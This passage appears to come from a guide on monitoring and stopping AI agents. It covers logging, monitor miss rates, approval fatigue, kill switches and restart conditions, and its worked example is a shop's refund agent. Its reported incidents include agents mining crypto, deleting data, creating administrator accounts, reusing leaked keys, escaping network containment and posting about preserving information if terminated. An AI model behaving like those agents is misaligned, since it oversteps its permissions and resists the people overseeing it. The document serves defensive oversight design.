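The mining looks like a specification failure, because the agent was allowed to run code on the processors and the permission evidently didn't restrict what the code was for. Blocking all outgoing connections except those to approved destinations would probably have stopped the mining, since mining for profit requires contact with other computers. The team later trained the model on examples of safe behaviour, and Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the team also tightened the model's restrictions.

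### A single harmful action

Caps work best when harm builds up gradually. The agent that deleted more than 200 of Summer Yue's emails did so while she was trying to stop it. If it had been limited to 30 deletions an hour after an initial burst of 10, it would have needed more than six hours to delete 200. The cap would have to count messages rather than calls, because many email systems can delete hundreds of messages in one call.

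A cap would have done little to protect Replit's users if the agent deleted their production database with a single command. It would also do little against an agent that publishes a password or a malicious software package, because the first publication may do most of the damage. A spending limit helps only if the harm has a price that the software can calculate before the call.

*Bounded Agents* accounts for this by limiting irreversible effects separately from computing costs, how far agents can delegate, the total damage an agent could do, and the sensitivity of the data. The agent can't raise any of these limits, and they can only fall as work passes from one agent to the next. The only safe limit for an action as destructive as deleting a production database is zero, which means withholding the permission or requiring a person's approval each time.

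## Monitoring what an agent does

A $50 refund limit won't stop the online shop's support agent from refunding $50 to a customer who was owed $5. Similarly, ROME mined cryptocurrency on processors it was allowed to use. An owner needs a record of what the agent did and a monitor to find out about such actions. A monitor is software that checks the agent's activity and raises an alert when something looks wrong.

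### What to record

Suppose the support agent refunds $30 for a broken lamp. The record of that call needs six things:

| What to record | In the lamp refund | What the owner can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The support agent's own identity and session | Which agent to suspend |
| Instruction | The text the model received, including the shop's rules | Whether the agent misread a rule or never received it |
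| Tool and arguments | The refund tool, the order, $30 and the original card | Whether the agent requested $30 or $300 |
| Permission used | The token and the rule that allowed the call | Whether the rule was too wide or the check failed |
| Result | The server's confirmation, refusal or error | Whether the money left the account |
| Who delegated the task | The customer's request, and any agent that passed it on | Who authorised the work |

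When one agent delegates a task to another, the logs may not show which person is responsible. For example, if a support agent passes a refund to a sub-agent, the payment server may log only the sub-agent and its valid credential. Surapani and colleagues consider such a call more dangerous than one without a credential, because it looks legitimate but nobody can trace it to a person. They cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems.

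The harness can preserve the link by giving each request a task identifier and attaching it to every call that follows, including calls by sub-agents. The owner also has to keep the logs long enough. In Chu's example of the fraudulent $2,000 refund, the agent had stored the malicious instruction six weeks earlier, so an owner who deleted logs after 30 days would no longer have a record of the cause.

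Full logs take up a lot of storage, and the personal data in them makes them attractive to thieves. The shop can leave out card numbers, limit who may read the logs, and store less detail for routine lookups than for refunds.

An agent should not be able to alter the logs used to monitor it. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write to every file on a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The directorate recommends giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete one.

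The enforcement point should write the record and send it to storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones. A hash chain exposes a change to an old entry, but someone who controlled the whole log could recompute the chain. A copy of the latest hash in a separate system would reveal the recomputed chain.

Proving what a person authorised is harder. A digital signature can show that the holder of a key delegated a task, but not that anyone intended a particular action by the agent, such as a refund. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST project plan, leaves open both how to make agent logs tamper-proof and how to link an agent's actions back to human authorisation.

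### What a monitor can watch

A monitor can watch an agent's tool calls, its use of networks and credentials, its written reasoning, or the activity inside the model.

Some of the best published figures on monitoring agents are for monitoring their tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for its coding agent. Harmless actions such as reading files go ahead without review. For riskier ones, a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then decides whether the user authorised the action. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might bias its decision, or the tool results, which might contain an attacker's text.

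Anthropic tested the monitor on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls and missed 17% of the overreaches. With only 52 overreaches, the true miss rate could plausibly be about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't authorised it to overwrite the project's history.

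*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed to catch composed escalation by also tracking which data went into each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in simulated office tasks. When the software blocked the calls that the monitor flagged, the share of unsafe actions that one agent completed fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

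Network and credential records cover activity that never passes through the harness. A firewall alert led Alibaba's team to discover ROME's mining, and unusual outgoing data alerted AISI to its agents' behaviour. Many companies already collect these records, so the extra cost is low. A connection to an unapproved destination is a strong signal, but the records rarely show why the agent made it. They are also weak evidence of misuse within an approved service, where a wrong refund looks much like a correct one.

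An agent's written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. OpenAI monitors reasoning together with actions. According to IT Brief UK, the company's monitor for internal coding agents covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the most severe alert. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how often the monitor misses problems, because employees could overlook the same ones. AISI reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable signal.

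A model's internal activity is the set of numbers it computes while processing text. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI uses classifiers to look for patterns in this activity. These classifiers could in principle detect a problem that doesn't show up in the model's reasoning or actions. But an owner who rents a model over the internet usually has no access to its internal activity.

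| Signal | What it reveals | Cost | Reliability in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The exact action, before it happens | An extra model call for risky actions | Anthropic's monitor missed 17% of real overreaches, with 0.4% false alarms |
| Network and credential use | Which systems the agent contacted, and with what access | Low where a company already keeps the records | Strong for unapproved destinations, weak for misuse of approved ones |
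| Written reasoning | The agent's stated plan and reasons | Another model has to read long texts | Useful, but becoming less dependable |
| Internal activity | Patterns that may accompany a violation | Access to the model's internals and extra computing | Miss and false-alarm rates do not appear to be public |

OpenAI's new monitoring, which combines several of these signals, requires 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Most owners would do better to start with tool calls and network records, which they can collect whichever model they use.

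Monitoring should also cover whole runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built for long tasks, that failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access to the model and added monitoring of entire runs before restoring limited use.

### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 200,000 tool calls a day, of which 20 are out of scope. A monitor that catches 90% of violations will flag 18 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 199,980 ordinary calls, it adds about 2,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred alerts is real.

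The share of alerts that are real, q, is:

q = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

Here p is the share of calls that are out of scope, d is the share of those that the monitor catches, and f is the share of ordinary calls that it flags. Because p is only 0.0001 in this example, f matters far more than d. Perfect detection would add only two real alerts a day, whereas lowering f to 0.01% would leave about 38 alerts a day, 18 of them real.

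The table assumes a person needs five minutes to check an alert. The last row applies the rates Anthropic measured to the same 200,000 calls, although another company's agents could produce different rates.

| Violations caught | False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alarms | Share real | Staff time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 18 | 2,000 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| 90% | 0.01% | 18 | 20 | 47% | 3 hours |
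| 83% | 0.4% | 17 | 800 | 2% | 68 hours |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the company would need 21 people working eight-hour shifts just to read the alerts. It would probably have fewer, and they would skim. At 0.01%, one person could investigate every alert in a morning.

Anthropic reduces false alarms with a two-stage check. A quick filter flags 8.5% of ordinary calls and misses 6.6% of overreaches. A slower check then reconsiders only the flagged calls. At 200,000 calls a day, the second check would remove about 16,200 false alarms but also let through about two more overreaches.

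False alarms are also a reason not to end a run automatically at every alert. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a task with 200 calls would have about a 55% chance of being stopped needlessly, if the errors are independent. Auto mode instead refuses the flagged call, tells the agent why and lets it look for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the model and asks a person.

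### Which alerts should pause the agent

An automatic pause is worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of interrupting legitimate work:

q × H > (1 − q) × C

H is the harm a real violation would do before a person could respond, and C is the cost of a needless pause. If 18 of 2,018 alerts are real, H must be more than 111 times C to justify pausing the agent on every alert. If 18 of 38 are real, H need only be slightly greater than C. An owner should calculate this separately for each type of alert, since some are much more reliable than others.

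| Alert | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to reach a system outside its task | Pause at once | Ordinary work rarely requires it, and outsiders may be harmed |
| The agent tries to change its permissions, its monitor or its logs | Pause at once | Later alerts may no longer be reliable |
| The agent uses another agent's credential | Pause at once | The credential may have leaked |
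| Log entries stop while the agent keeps working | Pause at once | Nobody can check its actions |
| The agent proposes a large or irreversible action | Hold that call until a person decides | The rest of the task can continue |
| Refunds are unusually frequent but below the cap | Review within the hour | The cap limits the loss |
| The software refuses one call and the agent carries on normally | Review the same day | The refusal has already prevented the harm |

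An incident at Anthropic shows why it matters where an agent sends data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. A review the next morning would have been too late, because strangers could already have copied the report.

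Alerts that can wait still need a deadline. OpenAI set one after the missed alert of 27 June, and its staff now have 30 minutes to rule out a severe alert. Whether 30 minutes is short enough depends on the other limits. With the shop's rate cap, a faulty agent could pay out at most $1,250 in that time, compared with $45,000 if it issued a refund every two seconds without the cap.

### Human approval and approval fatigue

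Holding an agent's tool call for human approval only helps if the reviewer examines it. Reviewers who get frequent requests can fall into the habit of approving them without reading them, which is called approval fatigue.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic, though most are probably safe. To measure how carefully people read the requests, the company had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

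143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused it about 17% of the time when they saw it early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the results when it made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. With less at stake, testers may also take less care than people working on their own projects, but that alone doesn't explain why the refusal rate fell as sessions went on.

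If people were equally inattentive in the example with 20 violations a day, they would stop about three. Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of the 105, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request didn't make the effect clear. For instance, a request to run a setup script may not show what the script will do.

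Asking people to set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people without a software background a simulated day with an assistant. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned tasks. People who decided on every action approved 40% of those 7.

Another group first set rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. This group blocked about 40% of all out-of-scope actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on everything. People weren't assigned to the groups fully at random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules. Some approvals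 were reasonable, such as letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

People seem to reject more unsafe requests when they have better information. In one scenario from Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file containing the raw invoices. Participants approved 55% of unsafe requests like this when they saw a short description of the next action, and 32.5% when they saw the user's original restriction and a full log. When the screen also connected the earlier steps to their combined effect, they approved 24.2%, though this last improvement could be due to chance.

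The fuller screen raised the typical decision time from 16 to 33 seconds, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which probably kept the 80 participants more alert than they would be at work, where nearly every request is harmless.

An owner should therefore require approval only for the few decisions that need it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that first refuses forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing in the approval request whether an action is reversible. It also warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines, so they are a poor reason to widen an agent's permissions.

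People may pay more attention to a whole plan than to single steps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. However, they may reject many plans because they dislike the approach, not because it is unsafe. A plan also can't include facts the agent hasn't found yet, so a shop whose agent handles refunds would still need to hold a large refund until a manager had seen the amount.

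Automatic review isn't always better than human review. Anthropic acknowledges that a 17% miss rate is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually checks every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Testing the monitor

An owner can measure a monitor's miss rate by staging harmless violations. The shop could create a fake customer order and have a test program request it through the support agent's normal route when no customer has asked about it. It could also plant a credential that gives no access to anything and check whether an attempt to use it raises an alert.

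The test should check whether the monitor flagged the planted call, whether the alert reached the person on duty, how long that person took to respond, and whether they made the right decision. Staff should know that such tests happen but not when. The people running the tests should keep a separate list of planted calls so that investigators can later tell them apart from real incidents.

Some of the planted cases should stay hidden from the people who improve the monitor, because they might otherwise fix only the examples they have seen. Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI safety, did this when it tested auto mode with artificial attacks inserted into records of real coding work. Anthropic improved the monitor using one set of attacks, and Apollo then tested it on another set that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately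 difficult, so neither figure estimates the miss rate in ordinary use.

Small tests can make a monitor look more reliable than it is. If a monitor catches all 30 planted violations, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. Confirming a false-alarm rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000 ordinary calls with no false alarms.

A test of a monitor, like a test of an enforcement layer, also has to separate the monitor's effect from the agent's own resistance to attack. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without such a safeguard, so the result is weak evidence that the monitor works.

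### Silent failures

A monitor can stop detecting violations without raising an error. The dashboard then shows no alerts, just as it would on a day without violations. This can happen when the software that collects the logs loses its connection, or when an update adds a tool that the monitor doesn't cover. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that tools can act outside a system's monitoring boundary, and that a faulty tool could leak data without anyone noticing.

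Many Claude Code users have broad permission rules, such as one that allows any Python program to run. Commands covered by these rules would bypass the monitor, so auto mode suspends the rules while it is on.

Knowing how many alerts a monitor usually produces can help its owner notice when it fails silently. If it normally produces 38 alerts a day, a day with none almost certainly means something has broken. But a monitor that normally produces two will have a day with none by chance about once a week, so the owner needs to plant a violation every day to check that alerts still arrive.

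The shop can also compare records from independent systems. If the payment server lists 412 refunds and the agent's log contains 397, then 15 refunds took a route the monitor didn't cover, or their log entries are missing. The shop should find those 15 before it relies on a lack of alerts.

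## Stopping an agent

If an alert turns out to be real, someone has to halt the model and any work the agent has already started. By then, the online shop's support agent may have queued refunds, handed work to a sub-agent or scheduled an overnight job. A kill switch is a mechanism outside the agent's reach that ends all of this activity and withdraws the agent's access.

### The stopping sequence

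A full stop takes six steps:

1. End the model's output, so that it can't propose more tool calls. This is quick, and nobody has to know yet what the agent has done.
2. Withdraw the agent's credentials. The servers that accept a credential have to start refusing it, because deleting the agent's copy leaves any other copy working.
3. Close its network connections. A session may stay open after its credential stops working, and the agent may be using outside services that never required one.
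4. Stop its sub-agents, scheduled jobs and queued calls. Finding them all can take hours, so the faster steps come first to limit what they can do in the meantime.
5. Preserve the evidence. Staff should save the logs, the agent's memory and the contents of its machines before anyone rebuilds them. For the same reason, they should suspend programs in the earlier steps instead of deleting them.
6. Reverse what can be reversed. Repairs come last because an active agent could repeat the damage, and because they can overwrite evidence.

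Software can carry out the first three steps at almost the same time. People doing them by hand should withdraw the credentials first if that is faster than halting the model.

The later steps can involve a lot of work. In July 2026, after stopping the ExploitGym runs, responders at OpenAI still had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created and shut down six groups of programs that models had started. They also had to disable 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages, according to OpenAI.

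### What remains after the model stops

In the shop, halting only the model could leave the following in place:

| What remains | What could still happen | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds in the payment queue | The payment server pays them | Clearing the queue |
| A sub-agent running on another company's model | It continues to issue refunds | Halting it separately and withdrawing its credential |
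| A scheduled job | It runs the next morning | Deleting the job after saving a copy |
| A copied token | Any program that has it can use it | Making the server refuse the token |
| A malicious instruction in the agent's memory | The agent follows it after a restart | Removing the entry after saving a copy |

On 19 July, agents at OpenAI using a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the shared package service, and used it to regain administrator access. Replacing the key would have made the copy useless, but responders can replace a key in time only if they know that an agent has taken it.

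A program can also keep running after the agent that started it is stopped. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents installed a program on the company's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Halting the models would have stopped new commands, but the program would have kept running and could have executed any command already waiting.

Stopping one agent would have achieved little in that case. METR (2026) found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Others could therefore have continued from what a stopped agent had left behind. Stopping all of them requires a complete list, which OpenAI evidently lacked at first. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down, but six days later OpenAI found and stopped another, little-used saved version.

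### Manual switches, circuit breakers and access that lapses

A manual switch lets a person stop an agent. This suits situations that no rule anticipated, but the person has to notice the problem and be able to reach the switch. Summer Yue noticed that OpenClaw was deleting her emails but couldn't stop it from her phone.

An automatic circuit breaker stops the agent when a measurement crosses a limit or a monitor raises a certain type of alert. The shop's breaker could trip if the agent proposed 20 refunds in ten minutes. A breaker works at any hour, but only for conditions someone has defined. A false alarm also interrupts legitimate work.

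In the remaining design, the agent's access lapses unless someone or something renews it. The shop could issue credentials that last five minutes and renew them only while the monitor is working and nobody has ordered a stop. It could then stop the agent by withholding the next renewal. The server that accepts the credential must check the expiry against its own clock, since the agent might be able to change the clock on the machine it runs on.

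| Design | If the network fails | If the operator doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Manual switch | The order may never arrive, and the agent may keep working | The agent keeps working |
| Automatic circuit breaker | It still works if it runs alongside the enforcement point, but a remote one may not | It stops the agent, but only for conditions it can recognise |
| Access that lapses | Access ends when the current credential expires | Access ends if a person has to renew it, but continues if software renews it automatically |

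Access that expires unless renewed handles failures best because the agent stops by default. But if the renewal service is down for longer than the credentials last, every agent that depends on it stops. With five-minute credentials, a six-minute outage would interrupt all of them. Longer-lived credentials let agents keep working through longer outages, but they also give a rogue agent more time before it loses access.

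An expiring credential doesn't cut off an active agent's access if the software renews it whenever the agent asks. Renewal has to depend on something the agent doesn't control, such as a signal from the monitor or a manager's confirmation at the start of each shift.

The designs work well together. In the shop, a breaker could stop the agent if it issued refunds unusually often, a manager could stop it for any other reason, and expiring credentials could end its access if both failed.

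### When an abrupt stop does harm

Suppose the shop halts its agent just after the payment server has sent a refund but before the confirmation arrives. The customer has the money, but the shop's records still list the refund as unpaid, so an employee may pay it again. The enforcement point should therefore stop accepting new calls but finish recording any call already in progress. If the connection has broken, staff can use the refund's single-use identifier to look up the result before anyone retries the refund.

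Stopping an agent halfway through a database change can leave some records in the old format and others in the new one. Where the database supports it, the software should make the change as a transaction, which either completes or has no effect.

An agent that runs an industrial process is harder to stop safely because the process continues without it. If an agent controls the cooling of a chemical reactor, cutting its connection could leave a valve in the wrong position while the temperature rises. The plant needs a separate controller that takes over when the agent stops and brings the reactor to a safe state. That state may require pumps to keep running, so cutting all power could be more dangerous than leaving the agent on for another minute.

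Before the agent starts work, the owner should decide on a safe state for each tool to enter when the agent is stopped. A refund tool, for example, should accept no new refunds and pass waiting customers to an employee. If stopping safely requires several steps, ordinary software should perform them with its own credential, limited to those steps, because the agent would have to keep its access to do the cleanup itself.

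### The time budget

A stop order can arrive quickly and still come too late. The longest time for which harm can continue is:

total time = detection + decision + propagation + remaining credential life

Detection is the time from the first bad action to the alert, and decision is the time from the alert until someone orders a stop. Propagation is the time from that order until the model halts. The remaining credential life matters because many servers check only a token's signature and expiry date, not whether the issuer has revoked it. A sub-agent or a program left running can therefore keep using a revoked token until it expires.

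For the shop, assume 5 minutes for detection, 10 minutes for a decision, 35 seconds for propagation and 60 minutes of remaining credential life. The total is 75 minutes and 35 seconds. The shop's rate cap, a burst of 10 refunds and then 30 an hour, would allow 47 refunds of $50 in that time, or $2,350. The table compares this with faster stops:

| Change | Total time | Refunds | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
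| None | 75 min 35 s | 47 | $2,350 |
| The order takes effect instantly | 75 min | 47 | $2,350 |
| A circuit breaker removes the 10-minute decision | 65 min 35 s | 42 | $2,100 |
| Credentials last 5 minutes | 20 min 35 s | 20 | $1,000 |
| Both the circuit breaker and 5-minute credentials | 10 min 35 s | 15 | $750 |

Shortening the credentials' lifetime to five minutes saves $1,350, while eliminating the 35 seconds saves nothing. The shop's daily budget of $2,000 would stop the refunds at 40 in the first three cases if it applied to the account that pays them.

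These are worst cases, which assume that the shop issued a new credential just before the halt and that something was left running to use it. If the payment server checks with the issuer before every refund, the last term shrinks to the time the withdrawal takes to reach the issuer's records.

Propagation matters much more without a rate cap. An agent that pays a refund every two seconds would pay 17 in 35 seconds and more than 2,200 in the full 75 minutes.

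### OpenAI's training pause and central halt system

Stopping an agent can fail even when monitoring works. On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

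With the same delays, the shop's rate cap would have allowed 94 refunds, not counting any made during the remaining life of the credentials. The network gap was an enforcement failure, because OpenAI had not meant the agent to have access to the live internet. A second, independent network block might have kept the agent offline, and a working shutdown would have limited the activity to minutes.

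OpenAI first stopped the affected run. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports. The company announced this wider pause about a week after the incident.

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a new central system for stopping models in the company's research infrastructure. The system connects research workloads that run models, including training, evaluation and data processing. OpenAI says it can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

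凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Control Room stops a job. The monitoring software sends Control Room the job's identifier. When the job next asks a model for output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores earlier permission checks. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay.

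Control Room thus resembles access that lapses, since a job can't continue for long without valid permission. It also fails closed, meaning that if it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers until it works again. That is reasonable for research, where an outage mainly causes delays, but would be dangerous for the reactor unless a separate controller could take over.

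The 35 seconds cover only propagation. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, the monitoring tools should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm (Fortune, 2026). An hour could therefore pass before the 35 seconds begin. Some stops should be faster, because the monitor can pause a job directly. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that training now runs offline and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

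This kind of automatic stop failed in September, so the connection between the monitor and the halt system needs as much testing as the halt itself. The 35-second figure doesn't show how quickly OpenAI can withdraw credentials or find programs that an agent has started elsewhere. The pause is good evidence that a leading company can suspend its most important training, but weak evidence about emergency stops, because OpenAI decided to pause only after it had stopped the affected run.

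### Who may order a stop

Everyone on duty should be able to pause an agent without asking a manager, but only a few named people should be able to restart it. A needless pause usually does much less harm than a late one. The shop would lose some time if an employee misread an alert and paused needlessly, but it could lose thousands of dollars if a real problem continued while the employee looked for someone with the authority to pause the agent.

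The stopping rules should also say what happens if nobody is sure whether to stop. AISI ended its runs within about an hour of its alert. In August, OpenAI said it would review the stop conditions in tests that outside organisations run on its models. With a written condition, such as stopping after any contact with a system outside the test, OpenAI's staff would have known on 27 June whether to stop.

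Outsiders also need a way to request a stop. Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems, but it had no control over the models at OpenAI. Owners can publish an emergency contact and include an identifier in their agents' requests, so that a victim knows whom to call. The person who answers must be able to stop the agent, or at least reach someone who can.

Wide access to the switch could let an intruder or an angry employee interrupt the business. The system should authenticate each person who orders a stop and log the order. For agents that control dangerous equipment, the switch should start the safe shutdown, so that nobody can cut the connection by accident.

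### Drills

A dashboard may show that an agent has stopped when only its model has stopped. The shop can test the whole shutdown process on a test agent with fake orders and a payment account that holds no real money. Staff set up the agent to break a rule, then record when the alert arrives, when someone orders the stop and when the last tool call succeeds. Afterward, they check that the agent's old credential no longer works and that its scheduled job doesn't run, and they compare the payment server's records with the agent's log.

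Some drills should include a second failure, such as a disconnected office network, the absence of the usual manager or a disabled automatic breaker. Such a drill might show, before a real incident, that staff can stop the agent only from one computer in the office. The shop should repeat the drill whenever the agent gets a new tool or starts running in a new place, because the stop may not cover the addition.

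The shop can also use the results to replace the assumptions in its time budget. If the manager takes 40 minutes to respond at night instead of the assumed 10, the shop can lower the night-time rate cap or let the breaker act without the manager.

### Conditions for restarting

Before restarting an agent, its owner should know which boundary failed, repair it and test the repair, even if the agent has gone quiet. In July, OpenAI repaired only the flaws it knew about, and its agents were soon back online. In September, the company set stricter conditions. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap, then do more red-teaming, which means attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses.

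OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes using the company's strongest models for this work. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Checking only the gap from September would probably have missed some of these problems.

OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved in the September incident, and instead planned a new run with changes to the model's alignment. This makes sense if training may have encouraged the behaviour, because repairing the network wouldn't change the model. An agent's owner who rents the model can't retrain it, but can switch to another model or restart the agent with fewer permissions.

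Queued work can also cause harm when a stop is lifted. OpenAI describes an outage in which a circuit breaker had paused some changes to the allocation of computing capacity, but automated systems kept queuing new changes based on outdated information. When the breaker was released, the queued changes all ran at once and took several model servers out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes. The shop should therefore discard refunds that its agent queued before the stop and have an employee review each customer's case again.

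The agent can then return to a small share of its work, with a lower cap and closer monitoring. IT Brief New Zealand reports that when OpenAI's model for long tasks broke its restrictions, the company added tests based on those incidents before allowing limited use again. The shop could likewise turn each wrong refund into a test case.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should also have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Such a document is useful only if its assumptions hold. OpenAI's earlier safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but detection didn't lead to a prompt stop.

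### The stop requirement in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate for the system, those people must be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

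The EU has postponed the requirement, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants would generally count as high-risk, but the shop's refund agent probably would not.

Article 14 sets no time limit for a stop and doesn't list the steps it must include. If a stop button halted only the model and leftover jobs kept rejecting applicants, the system would hardly be in a safe state, even though the button might look compliant. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that US lawmakers were also pushing for AI kill switches after the September incident.

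### Agents that might resist being stopped

A common objection to kill switches is that a capable agent might resist them. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* offers some evidence of such behaviour, reporting that OpenAI agents that used a German wiki posted about preserving information in case individual agents were terminated.

The best way to stop an agent is with a switch that doesn't need its cooperation. The software that runs the model can stop producing output, the payment server can reject the agent's credential, and a firewall can block its connection. The switch and the credentials that operate it must be outside every system the agent can reach. They also shouldn't depend on services that agents share, because OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one such service. If the switch fails closed, an agent that disables it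 also cuts off its own output.

This protection weakens when an agent runs on machines its owner doesn't control. If someone copies an agent built on a downloadable model to another computer, the original owner can withdraw the credentials the copy uses for the owner's services, but only whoever controls that computer, or the company hosting it, can halt the copy's model. The same limit applies to programs an agent has left on other people's servers. OpenAI could halt its models, but Hugging Face had to remove the agents' program from its own machines.
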